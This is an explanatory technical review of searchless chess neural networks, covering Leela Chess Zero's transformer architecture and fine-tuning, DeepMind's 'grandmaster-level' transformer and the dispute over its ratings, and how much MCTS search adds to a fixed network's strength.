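−Σ π log *p* = *H*(π) + *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ *p*)

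*H*(π) is the entropy of the target, which measures how spread out it is and doesn't depend on the network. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far *p* is from π. It grows without limit as the probability the network gives to a move that the search visited approaches zero. A network trained this way therefore learns to spread its probability across several moves in positions where the search spread its visits across them.

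The visit counts are also biased toward the old policy, because a move gets visits partly for the high probability that policy gave it, as the queen's capture did here. Further rounds of the loop reduce this bias, but each target still mixes the search's findings with the network's earlier estimates.

A network can also be trained on games that were recorded earlier. *On the Road to Perfection* (2021) distinguishes Leela's T networks, which learned through self-play, from its J networks, which learned from the T networks' recorded games and were stronger. Monroe and colleagues similarly trained Leela-CF, their strongest network, on games from the April 2024 run, using only those played after the engine's strength had levelled off. This avoided generating new games, by far the most computationally demanding part of the process, and the new network surpassed the one that had produced the data.

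In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained an earlier network on positions drawn from a collection of 500 million games, with about 200 positions each. The collection holds roughly 100 billion positions, counting repeats, which is nearly 190 times the number of distinct positions in ChessBench. Training used about 15 billion of them, and none of their runs overfitted.

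A student learns from a teacher network plus search, but Monroe and colleagues found little sign that it inherits that particular network's habits. In initial experiments, their transformers reached virtually the same strength whether the training games came from engines with convolutional networks or with transformers. They conclude that the teaching engine's strength matters far more than its type of network. This fits the idea that the student mostly learns what the search found, but they report the result in a single sentence without figures, so it's hard to know how closely they matched the two kinds of teacher.

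### From convolutions to squares as tokens

Leela's early networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's. Such a network stores a set of numbers for each square and repeatedly updates them using the numbers of the adjacent squares. Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology* lists typical sizes of 10 to 24 blocks of layers, with 128 to 320 numbers, called "filters", per square. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* explains that information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven steps to reach a1, although a bishop covers that distance in one move. The networks had trouble with ideas that involved distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind one another.

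In a transformer, any square can read from any other in a single layer. Each of Leela's 64 square tokens starts with 112 numbers. Of these, 96 record which of the 12 kinds of piece stood on the square in the current position and the seven before it. Others mark repeated positions, castling rights, the side to move and the count for the fifty-move rule. (Two of the 112 are a constant 0 and a constant 1, left over from an old aid that helped convolutional networks find the edge of the board.)

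Switching to a transformer alone made Leela's policy only slightly stronger. The first transformer, BT1, was finished in August 2022. Without search, it played 13 Elo points better than T78, the strongest convolutional network, though it had fewer than half the parameters. BT2 gained another 110 points with even fewer parameters. It had more layers and attention heads, and a new component called smolgen.

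Smolgen gives attention a sense of chess geometry. An attention head computes a score for each pair of squares before turning the scores into the weights *A<sub>ij</sub>*. With smolgen, the score is

*e<sub>ij</sub>* = *q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>* / √*d* + *B<sub>ij</sub>*(position)

The first part is ordinary attention, which compares a "query" vector from square *i* with a "key" vector from square *j*, each of length *d*. The second part, *B<sub>ij</sub>*, is a bias that smolgen computes from the whole board. In the version that Leela Chess Zero describes, smolgen shrinks each square's vector to 32 numbers, joins the 64 shortened vectors and compresses the result to 256 numbers. From those it computes a separate list of 256 weights for each head, which set how much each of 256 learned templates contributes to that head's bias. Each template has 4,096 entries, one for every pair of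 squares.

A fixed attention bias can link squares that are a rook's or knight's move apart. Smolgen makes the bias depend on the position, so a head can, for example, weaken links between distant squares when pawns block the board. Leela's developers estimate that a fixed bias made the network play as if it were 50% larger, and that smolgen added about as much again while slowing the network by 10%. They found little benefit from enlarging the MLPs.

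Monroe and colleagues call the component Geometric Attention Bias and the whole architecture Chessformer. In one example, the ordinary part of attention picks out important pieces, while the bias picks out squares a rook's move away from White's rook on c1. Together they direct attention from the rook's square to a pinned black knight on c5. To test whether the two parts generally differ in this way, Monroe and colleagues compared attention patterns in 30,000 positions, using a sister network trained to predict human moves. For a given square, the bias pattern was similar across positions, with an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.23 for ordinary attention. Between different squares in the same position, the bias patterns were almost uncorrelated (0.005), while the ordinary attention patterns were very similar (0.82). So the bias mostly carries information about geometry, and ordinary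 attention mostly carries information about the position as a whole.

The learned geometry can go wrong. Leela Chess Zero's developers describe a head in BT4 that normally finds which enemy pieces can move to a given square. In one position, a black knight and a black bishop could both reach f6, but the head also selected a second knight, on d4, which could not. The developers think the head uses a heuristic, selecting any piece of the right type at a knight's, bishop's or rook's distance. The d4 knight is the right type, but it stands a bishop's move from f6.

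The policy head turns each square's final vector into two new ones, one for the square as a starting point and one for it as a destination. The score for a move from *i* to *j* is the product of *i*'s starting vector and *j*'s destination vector. These scores fill a 64 × 64 table. The program discards illegal moves, then converts the remaining scores to probabilities. Castling counts as a king move of two squares, and promotions get a small extra term for the choice of piece. The design is older than Leela's transformers. According to Leela Chess Zero, the T80 training run began in April 2022 with this kind of policy head on a convolutional body.

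### Testing the geometry

BT1 and BT2 differ in several ways, so comparing their results can't isolate smolgen's contribution. Monroe and colleagues ran a more controlled test with four small eight-layer networks, all trained on Leela's games for the same number of steps. One added a learned vector to each square to mark its location ("absolute"). Another used a fixed bias for each horizontal and vertical distance between squares ("relative"). The other two used Geometric Attention Bias (GAB).

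| Position method | Parameters | Computation per position | Policy accuracy | Puzzles solved | Elo, policy-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3.67 million | 210 million operations | 56.6% | 61.0% | 0 |
| Relative | 3.67 million | 210 million operations | 57.5% | 63.2% | +40 |
| GAB, smaller network | 2.51 million | 131 million operations | 57.0% | 61.5% | −4 |
| GAB | 4.01 million | 228 million operations | 58.5% | 64.2% | +83 |

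The Elo figures have a margin of about 18 points, so the order of the three networks of similar size is clear. The one-point gap between GAB and the relative method on puzzles is within the margin of error. The smaller GAB network is perhaps the most informative result, because it matched the absolute method with about 60% of the computation. Accuracy at predicting the game's result rose only from 88.7% to 89.0%, so the geometry helped the networks choose moves much more than it helped them judge who was winning.

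The test covers only the position method, and only in networks about a fiftieth the size of Leela-CF. Monroe and colleagues also argue for square tokens and for the start-and-destination policy head, but they report no comparable experiment for either. Their criticism of DeepMind's design, which reads the board as a line of text, is plausible but has not been tested directly.

### Which network is which

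The names of Leela's networks have caused confusion. Ruoss and colleagues compared their transformers with a Leela network called T82, which they described as convolutional, with 768 filters and 15 blocks, though they could find no documentation of its architecture at the time. Jenner and colleagues studied T82-768x15x24h, which is a transformer with 15 layers, 768 numbers per square and 24 attention heads in each layer. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks*, the official download page, still lists its transformers under the old column headings "Filters" and "Blocks", which probably explains the mistake. Ruoss and colleagues were therefore comparing two kinds of transformer, so any difference in strength doesn't show how transformers compare with convolutional networks.

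| Name | Type | Parameters | Layers | Numbers per square | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78, probably also "Leela-CNN" | Convolutional | 195 million | 40 | 512 | none |
| T82 | Transformer | 109 million | 15 | 768 | 24 |
| BT4, almost certainly also "Leela-CF" | Transformer | 191 million | 15 | 1,024 | 32 |
| CF-240M | Transformer | 243 million | 15 | 1,024 | 32 |

Miłosz and colleagues treat BT4 and Leela-CF as the same network because their dimensions and their scores on the same 10,000 puzzles match. But Leela's developers date BT4 to February 2024, while Leela-CF's training games come from a run in April 2024. The developers also describe smolgen as joining the 64 shortened vectors, whereas Leela-CF averages over the squares. A later training run under the same name could explain both differences.

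Monroe and Chalmers' earlier paper also calls its network, CF-240M, a Chessformer. CF-240M encodes position differently from Leela-CF, so its results don't carry over to Leela-CF. Similarly, findings about T82's internals may not hold for BT4, because the two networks share a basic design but differ in size and training.

### Training for play without search

A network trained to copy a search is not trained to play without one, and Miłosz and colleagues point to two mismatches. The visit counts show how much the search explored each move, which is only a rough guide to which move wins most often when the player can't search on later moves either. The training games also contain positions that a searching engine reaches, while a network playing alone makes different mistakes and reaches different positions.

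To address both, they took BT4 and continued its training with self-play in which both sides played by policy alone. After each move, the program calculated the move's advantage, meaning how much it improved on what the value head had expected:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *v*(*s′*)) − *v*(*s*)

Here *v* is the expected score for the side to move, with a draw counting as half, and *s′* is the position after the move, with the opponent to play. If *v* is 0.50 before the move and 0.40 for the opponent after it, the advantage is +0.10. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely. Except at the end of a game, this signal comes entirely from the value head, so the method depends on that head already being good.

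Training of this kind tends to collapse. It can only reward moves that the network tries, so a move whose probability falls near zero may never get another chance. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over all legal moves, including terrible ones. Miłosz and colleagues replaced it with what they call prior-directed exploration, a penalty for dropping moves that the original BT4 considered promising:

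loss = −*A* log *p*(*a*) + β *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p*<sub>BT4</sub> ‖ *p*) + value loss

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The order of the two policies inside the KL divergence also matters. Suppose BT4 gives a move 30% and the new policy lowers it to 0.1%. In the "forward" order shown here, that move adds 0.3 × log(0.3/0.001), or about 1.7, to the divergence, and the amount keeps growing as the probability falls. In the reverse order, common in the training of language models, the same move contributes almost nothing, so the policy can drop it with little penalty.

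They also tied the randomness of play to the value head's uncertainty. The network sampled moves roughly in proportion to its policy when the result was in doubt, and played almost only its first choice when the game was decided. In one endgame, BT4's policy gave a 69% probability to the only move that mates at once and 27% to a check that doesn't, and the adjustment raised the mating move's probability to 100%.

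The extra training lasted only 2,000 steps with 1,024 games in parallel, or about two million positions. The table shows results for the versions with adjusted randomness and for a control that Miłosz and colleagues trained directly on puzzle solutions. All played by policy alone.

| Training after BT4 | 100,000 puzzles solved | Puzzles rated 2400 or higher | Elo compared with BT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
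| None | 93.85% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Self-play, no penalty or bonus | 94.06% | 60.5% | +10 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.90% | 62.3% | −6 |
| Self-play, reverse KL | 94.83% | 62.7% | +16 |
| Self-play, forward KL | 94.87% | 62.7% | +12 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.80% | 68.0% | −258 |

The forward penalty helped most with deep tactics, raising the share of mate-in-four puzzles solved from 77.2% to 81.4%. It increased playing strength only slightly. The best forward version, which used ordinary randomness, was rated 17 points above BT4 and scored 52% against it over 1,000 games. Each rating has a margin of error of about 8 points, and Miłosz and colleagues trained each version only once, so the ranking among the better ones could easily change. They acknowledge this and don't claim that the forward penalty gives a stronger player than the reverse one.

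The two penalties produced different policies. Miłosz and colleagues measured the probability each network gave to the whole winning line of the hardest puzzles. The geometric mean was 0.20 for BT4, 0.24 with the forward penalty, 0.18 with the reverse penalty and 0.01 with no penalty. The network with no penalty also put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence for the first four moves of the game.

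BT4 had nearly solved most of the puzzles that the fine-tuned network newly solved. In 71% of the positions where BT4 chose a wrong move, it had ranked the right one second, and the fine-tuned network corrected 29% of those. It corrected none of the 390 positions where BT4 had given the right move a probability below 5%. The extra training therefore reordered moves that the search-trained policy already favoured, without finding ones it had dismissed. It used only two million positions, though, and longer training might do more.

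As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 for the same 2,000 steps on solutions from the Lichess puzzle database, after removing the puzzles in their tests. It improved on new puzzles far more than any self-play version did, but it won only 169 of 1,000 games against the original BT4, drawing 101 and losing 730. Similarly, a network trained with an extreme entropy bonus still solved 83% of a set of 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games.

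Miłosz and colleagues attribute the control's collapse to the change in positions. Every puzzle has a winning move, but most positions in a game do not, so a network trained only on puzzles gets no training in quiet moves. They did not test this explanation separately, for instance by mixing puzzles with ordinary positions. Whatever the cause, a network can become much better at puzzles while becoming much worse at playing full games, so a puzzle score can't replace a rating.

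## How strong the searchless networks are

In blitz games on Lichess, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game, DeepMind's largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots, which are accounts run by programs. Ruoss and colleagues based the human rating on 174 games and the bot rating on 228. The ratings are almost 600 points apart. If both came from one pool of players, a player rated 2895 would be expected to score 97% against one rated 2299.

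### One network, several ratings

The two sets of games differed only in who could play the bot. For the lower rating, it accepted challenges from anyone, but humans on Lichess seldom challenge bots and made up less than 4.5% of its opponents. For the higher rating, it accepted challenges only from humans.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. They fixed its scale by assigning the 270-million-parameter network its rating against bots, 2299. The results therefore show the rating gaps between the network and the other entrants, but not whether 2299 or 2895 is the better estimate of its strength.

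In *CHSM8*, a technical report on a chess transformer that follows instructions about playing style, Badanin (2026) had each of DeepMind's networks play 1,000 games against Stockfish, using its built-in handicap to give it a nominal rating of 2000. DeepMind's largest network scored about 95%, which the Elo formula converts to a rating of 2505. Badanin then used a Bradley-Terry fit, which finds the player ratings that make the results of all 64,746 games in the study most likely. This gave the network a rating of 2418.

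| Opponents of DeepMind's largest network | Games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, Lichess blitz | 174 | 2895 |
| Almost all bots, Lichess blitz | 228 | 2299 |
| Handicapped Stockfish (Badanin) | 1,000 | 2505 |
| Handicapped Stockfish and Badanin's three networks | 3,982 | 2418 |

The puzzle score varies less, from 93.5% in the preprint to 95.4% in the conference version, which used the HL-Gauss loss. Monroe and colleagues got 94.2% when they ran DeepMind's final networks on the same 10,000 puzzles. The conference version repeats the preprint's Lichess ratings despite its new puzzle score, so those ratings were probably measured on the earlier network.

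### Why humans and bots rate it so differently

Ruoss and colleagues don't know exactly what causes the gap, but they suggest three explanations. First, humans tend to resign hopeless positions, while many bots play on. This matters because the network cannot tell a quick win from a slow one and sometimes fails to finish a won game, even though the program uses Stockfish in some of those positions. Second, humans mostly play other humans and bots other bots, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart. Third, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than humans do.

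Each explanation could be tested. For resignations, one could count as a win every game against a bot in which Stockfish evaluated the network's position as completely winning, then recompute the rating. For drift between the pools, one could enter a few unchanging engines in both. If their ratings were also about 600 points higher against humans, drift would explain nearly all of the gap. For tactical mistakes, one could compare how often humans and bots found the refutation after the network blundered. Ruoss and colleagues didn't investigate further because the question wasn't central to their paper.

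DeepMind's own results suggest that the difference between the bot and human pools accounts for a good part of the 596-point gap. Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, or about a second and a half per turn, reached only 2713 against bots on Lichess, 182 points below the transformer's rating against humans. Yet in DeepMind's tournament Stockfish finished 407 points above the transformer, a lead that corresponds to a score of about 91%. Modern Stockfish is also far too strong for any human at that speed, while 2713 is an ordinary blitz rating for a grandmaster, according to a Lichess regular who commented on *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*. So the same rating seems to require much stronger play in the bot pool than in the human one. Stockfish's rating is imprecise because it comes from just 30 games, but the error is probably too small to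 reverse this conclusion. It's still unclear how much of the gap the pools explain.

### Is it grandmaster level?

The preprint had "grandmaster-level" in its title and placed the network in "grandmaster territory" because of its 2895 rating. Soon afterwards, the *Skepticism* post questioned whether that rating meant what readers would assume.

The post's author guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings. That would put the network at roughly 2600 to 2700, above the 2500 that a grandmaster needs. But the author was less sure of the conversion above a FIDE rating of about 2200, because the strongest players on a site mostly face weaker opponents, which may inflate their ratings. Magnus Carlsen's peak Lichess rating was 500 points above his peak FIDE rating, and subtracting 500 points would put the network at about 2400, below the threshold. The Lichess regular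 disagreed, writing that most grandmasters are rated between 2600 and 2800 in blitz and that players with lesser titles rarely pass 2800. Both estimates are informal, and neither comes from a study of players with both ratings.

The post also raised the question of who the human opponents were. Lichess never pairs people with bots automatically, so anyone who played the network had picked it from a list of bots and challenged it. These players may differ from the rest of the pool. The DeepMind researchers had recruited players of about national master strength to comment on the network's games but hadn't published any games between those players and the network, which was another complaint in the post.

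Two of the researchers replied in the comments that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans ranging from beginners to grandmasters. They added that many accounts rated around 1500 belonged to much stronger players. They also said that publishing matches with grandmasters was difficult for legal and statistical reasons, and because strong players don't like to lose in public. The post's author accepted this and added a note at the top saying that the bot was as good as described.

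The 6–0 result is strong evidence about that one opponent. An equal player would win six games in a row at most once in 64 attempts, and a player 200 points stronger would do it about one time in five, or less often if some games ended in draws. But the researchers didn't name the grandmaster, and they wrote that they had played several grandmasters and beaten "some", so this may have been the best of several results.

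The record of 2 losses in 365 games is harder to turn into a rating. If the network had won all the others, it would have performed about 900 points above its average opponent. With 20 draws, which the reply neither reports nor rules out, the figure would be about 590. When a player wins nearly every game, a few results can move the estimate by hundreds of points, and the estimate also depends heavily on the strength of the opposition. Strong players on low-rated accounts would have made the network look weaker than it was, because each draw or loss against them would have lowered its rating too much.

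All of these games were blitz, whereas the grandmaster title depends on slow games. Another commenter pointed out that a player without search doesn't improve with more thinking time. In a timing test in the conference version, DeepMind's largest network took an average of 57 milliseconds to choose a move, which comes to under four seconds for a 60-move game. A human with two hours would calculate more and blunder less than in blitz, so the network's rating against humans would very likely fall as the games got longer, though nobody has measured by how much.

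Slow games would also give opponents time to prepare. The network chose its first five moves with a little randomness and then always played its top choice. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that opponents who play it repeatedly might find weaknesses they could exploit reliably. They also write in the preprint that the grandmaster claim held against human opponents on Lichess and that they had not tested the network under official tournament conditions.

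The evidence that Leela's networks are grandmaster-level is weaker. Lin and colleagues say BT4 reaches that level using its policy alone, but the only result they report against a human is a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100. A player rated 2300 would win five straight games against a 2100 opponent up to a quarter of the time, so a player well below grandmaster strength could have achieved the same result.

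Miłosz and colleagues, who work with the same network, deliberately write "master" instead of "grandmaster". They note that grandmaster labels in this field are based on online blitz or on games between engines, and that none of the networks has played at classical time controls. Their caution seems right. DeepMind's network can reasonably be called "grandmaster level in online blitz", but nobody has tested the broader claim that it plays at grandmaster level.

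### Leela's networks against DeepMind's

The preprint also claimed that its transformer was, as far as its authors knew, the strongest chess engine without explicit search. They compared it with AlphaZero's network, which was rated 1620 in their tournament when it played by policy and 1853 when it played by value maximisation. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that plays from the written record of a game, reached 1755 against bots on Lichess. DeepMind's transformer was far ahead of both. But the comparison left out Leela's transformers, as readers of the *Skepticism* post noticed. One wrote that Leela's developers had fairly regularly been claiming grandmaster strength for their policy networks.

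The Leela (Lc0) developers responded within weeks. In a blog post of 21 February, they reported testing their networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800 (Lc0, 2024). The latest networks scored well above DeepMind's when they chose moves by value maximisation, as DeepMind's does, and BT4 scored higher even by policy alone. However, the developers read DeepMind's scores from the preprint's chart instead of running its network on the same puzzles, and a lead on puzzles need not carry over to full games.

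Later that year, Monroe and Chalmers played their network CF-240M against DeepMind's largest transformer, with 1,000 games for each way of choosing moves. CF-240M was 48 Elo points ahead by policy alone and 86 ahead by value maximisation, or scores of about 57% and 62%. These results need no conversion between rating pools because the two networks played each other directly.

By then DeepMind had dropped "grandmaster-level" from its paper's title for the conference version, which kept the 2895 rating. That version also added three players based on Leela's T82 network, one using the policy, one using value maximisation and one using full search. It referred readers to the Leela developers' own paper for the newer design.

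Monroe and colleagues' *Chessformer* (May 2026) has the fullest comparison so far, a tournament in which each pair of players played 200 games. The rating scale again puts DeepMind's largest network at 2299.

| Network | Chooses moves by | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billion operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF | Value maximisation | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Leela-CF | Policy only | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
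| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | Value maximisation | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 |
| DeepMind, 136 million | Value maximisation | 2257 ± 36 | 92.7% | 215 |
| Leela-CNN | Value maximisation | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Leela-CNN | Policy only | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| DeepMind, 9 million | Value maximisation | 2044 ± 42 | 86.2% | 14.2 |

Leela-CF's lead over DeepMind's largest network implies that it would score about 61% against that network when playing by policy and 72% when playing by value maximisation. The policy version uses one fifty-sixth of the computation that DeepMind's network does. The real gap is probably larger, because Monroe and colleagues assumed 20 legal moves per position when they calculated the computation for value maximisation, and the positions in ChessBench averaged 29. With 29 legal moves, DeepMind's network would need about 620 billion operations to choose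 a move, some 80 times as many as Leela-CF's policy.

The tournament compares finished players, so it can't show how much of Leela's lead comes from its chess-specific design and how much from its training data. Leela's networks also see earlier positions, which helps them handle repetitions. Both this tournament and the 2024 match come from people who helped build Leela's networks, so an outside check would be useful. Badanin tried to include Leela in the October 2026 measurements, but its engine kept crashing on the machines.

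The ratings above also don't show how Leela-CF would do against humans. Their absolute level is based on 228 games that DeepMind's network played on Lichess, mostly against bots. If Monroe and colleagues had set the scale by that network's rating against humans, every entry in the table would be 596 points higher, and Leela-CF would be rated 3062 with the same results.

### Who got there first

The tournament makes it possible to roughly date the dispute. Leela Chess Zero has published how much stronger each of its transformers was than the convolutional T78 when both played by policy alone. If T78 is Monroe and colleagues' Leela-CNN, which scored 2096, adding the published gains to 2096 gives the older networks ratings on the same scale as DeepMind's.

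| Network | Date | Gain over T78 | Estimated rating, policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT1 | August 2022 | +13 | 2109 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | +123 | 2219 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | +179 | 2275 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | +270 | 2366 |

The estimate for BT4 is close to the 2374 that Monroe and colleagues measured for Leela-CF, which is almost certainly the same network, so the method seems to work reasonably well. Value maximisation added 72 points for Leela-CNN and 92 for Leela-CF. If it added about 80 for the networks in between, BT2, from March 2023, would have been level with DeepMind's transformer, and BT3, from October, four months before DeepMind's preprint, would have been some 55 points ahead. The margins of error are around 40 points, so the evidence that BT2 was level is weak, and the evidence that BT3 was ahead is only fairly good.

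Leela's developers therefore probably had the stronger searchless player first. DeepMind was the first to publish a substantial record against humans. Judging by Miłosz and colleagues' survey of the evidence, it is still the only group in this line of work to have done so. DeepMind was asking how far a general method could go, and that question doesn't depend on who had the stronger player first.

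### The newest measurements

Badanin played networks against handicapped Stockfish, covering more kinds of network than any earlier comparison. Most of these networks choose a move without search, and several learned only from human games.

| Network | What it learned from | Against handicapped Stockfish | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 136 million | Stockfish's evaluations | 2584 | 2431 ± 21 |
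| DeepMind, 270 million | Stockfish's evaluations | 2505 | 2418 ± 21 |
| DeepMind, 9 million | Stockfish's evaluations | 2403 | 2321 ± 17 |
| Maia-3 | Human games | 2271 | 2271 ± 15 |
| CHSM8, strongest general version | Human games | 1890 | 2006 ± 10 |

In Badanin's study, DeepMind's middle-sized network finishes ahead of its largest one, although the largest came out ahead by 75 points in the 2024 tournament and by 42 in the 2026 one. The reversal is probably due more to the test than to the networks. They scored about 97% and 95% against the handicapped engine, and this difference of under two percentage points becomes 79 rating points. The Bradley-Terry fit puts the gap at 13 points, which is within the margin of error. The two networks played each other in both tournaments but not in Badanin's study, where they met only opponents who lost to them most of the time.

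The gap between the smallest and largest DeepMind networks also looks much smaller here, at about 100 points instead of 250 to 300. Weak opposition could explain this too, since a player doesn't have to be very good to punish an engine that makes deliberate mistakes.

Badanin found that results against Stockfish don't always predict results between networks. The CHSM8 version in the table was rated 1890 against Stockfish, while Otter, a small network that imitates human play, was rated 2021. Yet the CHSM8 version scored 56% against Otter over 1,000 games. A single rating for each network can't account for results like these, and Badanin warns that this also makes the error margins from the Bradley-Terry fit too narrow.

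Maia-3 is the most surprising entry because Monroe and colleagues trained it only to predict human moves, without engine evaluations, and it has just 79 million parameters. With both players' ratings set to 2800, it came within about 150 points of DeepMind's largest network in the combined fit. Imitating strong humans can evidently produce strong play, although the networks trained on search are still stronger.

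One language model, QUEEN, also did well, with a rating of 2354 over 200 games. It writes out its reasoning before each move. It took about 35 seconds per move, compared with 23 milliseconds for DeepMind's largest transformer, and could work through continuations in its text, so it isn't searchless in the same sense. Its developers had reported a rating of 2697, so its rating, like that of DeepMind's network, changed by hundreds of points depending on the test.

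### How far the evidence reaches

At least one of these networks, DeepMind's, beats nearly all humans at blitz. Its Lichess rating would still correspond to about 2400 on FIDE's scale after a 500-point discount, the largest in the *Skepticism* debate. Very few players reach 2400, which is the threshold for the international master title, one step below grandmaster.

The same conclusion about Leela's networks rests on indirect evidence. They beat DeepMind's network, which beats people, but Badanin's results show that this kind of inference can be wrong. An error large enough to change the conclusion seems unlikely, since Leela-CF would have to be hundreds of rating points worse against humans than its results against DeepMind's network suggest. A few hundred blitz games against humans on Lichess would settle the question.

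The gap to engines that search is much clearer, because it was measured in direct games. Stockfish finished 407 points above DeepMind's transformer while running for 1.5 seconds per move, in an awkward set-up that forced it to spend equal time on good and terrible moves. The gap is larger in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which describes an engine built on a small computing budget that is rated 1,658 by policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

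## What explicit search still adds

Stockfish and DeepMind's transformer differ in more than search, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of search alone. A cleaner test keeps the network fixed and changes only how the program uses it. Ruoss and colleagues did this for their conference paper, using AlphaZero's network and Leela's T82. Each network played by policy alone, by value maximisation, and with 400 simulations (passes through the search loop) of MCTS per move.

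| Player | Elo | Expected score of the searching version against it | Puzzles solved | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 98% | 56.1% | 4.5 ms |
| AlphaZero, value maximisation | 1992 | 94% | 82.0% | 127 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 96% | 88.6% | 4.3 ms |
| Leela, value maximisation | 2418 | 93% | 95.9% | 117 ms |
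| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | | 99.6% | 116 ms |

(The preprint's tournament had fewer players and gave AlphaZero's network lower ratings.)

Search adds 566 Elo to Leela's policy network and 693 to AlphaZero's. At that gap, Leela's policy network would score about four points in a 100-game match against Leela with search. The gap was smaller against bots on Lichess, where Leela's policy network reached 2224, its value network 2318, and Leela with search 2620, but each rating rests on only 37 to 46 games.

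Value maximisation, which evaluates each legal move once, puts Leela 126 points above its policy with about 30 evaluations. MCTS with 400 evaluations adds another 440. Looking at replies therefore seems to be a much better use of evaluations than looking once at every move, although some of the 440 points may arise because MCTS combines the policy and value heads, while the two searchless versions use one each.

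Search seems to matter less in puzzles than in full games. DeepMind's largest transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search, yet AlphaZero finished 171 Elo points higher in the tournament, which corresponds to an expected score of 73% against the transformer. One likely reason is that a puzzle starts when a winning move exists, whereas in a game the player has to avoid mistakes on every move. A player who blunders once in 100 moves will blunder in about a third of 40-move games, compared with 4% for a player who blunders once in 1,000 moves. The chess masters who reviewed the transformer's games for Ruoss and colleagues attributed most of its losses against bots to a single tactical blunder per game.

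The times in the table depend on implementation as well as on the number of evaluations. Leela's search took no longer than value maximisation, although it used many more evaluations. Ruoss and colleagues evaluated the legal moves one after another, while Leela's search presumably sends positions to the chip in batches. Policy-only play is still about 27 times faster than either.

### How search overrules a bad first choice

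Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* describes 44 games that grandmaster Andrew Tang played in 2018 against an early version of Leela with search switched on. Tang drew six games and won one. In the game he won, each side had 15 seconds, and Leela lost its queen to a simple tactic.

Leela, playing Black, captured on d4 with its queen. White's bishop, which stood between the two queens, moved to h7 with check. Black's king took the bishop, and White's queen captured Black's queen. Leela's policy was wrong about both Black's move and White's reply, since it gave the queen's capture a probability of 90% and the bishop check only 10% among White's replies.

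With enough time, MCTS can recover from both errors. Nearly all the early simulations follow the queen's capture, and most continue with replies that the policy ranks above the check. Suppose ten of these return an average value of +0.3 for Black. Meanwhile, the search's bonus for neglected moves raises the priority of the bishop check until a simulation tries it. If that simulation returns −0.9 for Black, the check becomes White's best reply so far, and later simulations tend to follow it. After four simulations of the check, each returning −0.9, the average for the queen's capture is (10 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.9) / 14, or about −0.04, which is worse than a quiet alternative worth 0.

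At this point the program would still play the blunder, because it chooses the move with the most visits. The capture has 14 visits and the alternative perhaps one or two. The search has to keep running until the alternative has more visits, which takes longer because the capture still gets some of the simulations due to its 90% policy probability.

These values are invented, but they show why a very short search can fail even after it reaches the refutation. In the actual game, Leela spent less than a tenth of a second on the move. Lichess estimated that a quarter of a second would have been enough to avoid the blunder.

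### The student and its teacher

In the conference paper's tournament, DeepMind's largest transformer was rated 2299. Stockfish, using the settings that produced the transformer's training labels, was rated 2711. That 412-point gap gives the transformer an expected score of 9% against Stockfish. On the 10,000 puzzles, the transformer failed about 460 and Stockfish about 20.

Even this understates what Stockfish can do in the time, because the teacher had to divide its time equally among the legal moves. Ruoss and colleagues also entered a version that had the same total time, about 1.5 seconds per turn, but could divide it unequally. It was rated 2935, 224 points higher. A normal search can reject a terrible move almost immediately and use the time saved on moves that might be best.

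The transformer's trouble with repetitions and with finishing won games accounts for part of the gap, but it doesn't explain the missed tactics.

A larger network might close more of the gap. DeepMind's networks were rated 2025 with 9 million parameters, 2259 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million. The last doubling added 40 points, down from about 60 per doubling between the two smaller networks. Even if every further doubling added 40, the network would need about ten more to match its teacher, or some 275 billion parameters. This is a crude extrapolation from three networks trained on the same data, and the last gain has a margin of error of about 20 points. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether more scale would be enough.

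A better design could also narrow the gap to the teacher. Leela-CF, playing by value maximisation, was rated 2466 in a later tournament with the same 2299 anchor. That would close about 40% of the gap, though its training data may account for some of the gain. The teacher would still be about 245 points ahead, enough to score around 80% against it.

Another possible cause is that the transformer has a fixed number of layers, while a search can continue along a forcing line until the position settles. Stockfish gained 224 points when it could divide its time freely, which shows how valuable this flexibility is within a search. Its absence plausibly explains much of the transformer's gap to Stockfish, but no experiment here isolates the effect. DeepMind's test of network depth doesn't settle the question, because each network used the same number of layers for every position. A more direct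 test would be to train a network that can repeat some of its layers in difficult positions, then check whether the gap narrows.

### Better networks in searching engines

Search remains useful as networks get stronger, because it can use the stronger network too. Leela still led AlphaZero by 388 points when each used 400 simulations, compared with 515 when both played by policy alone.

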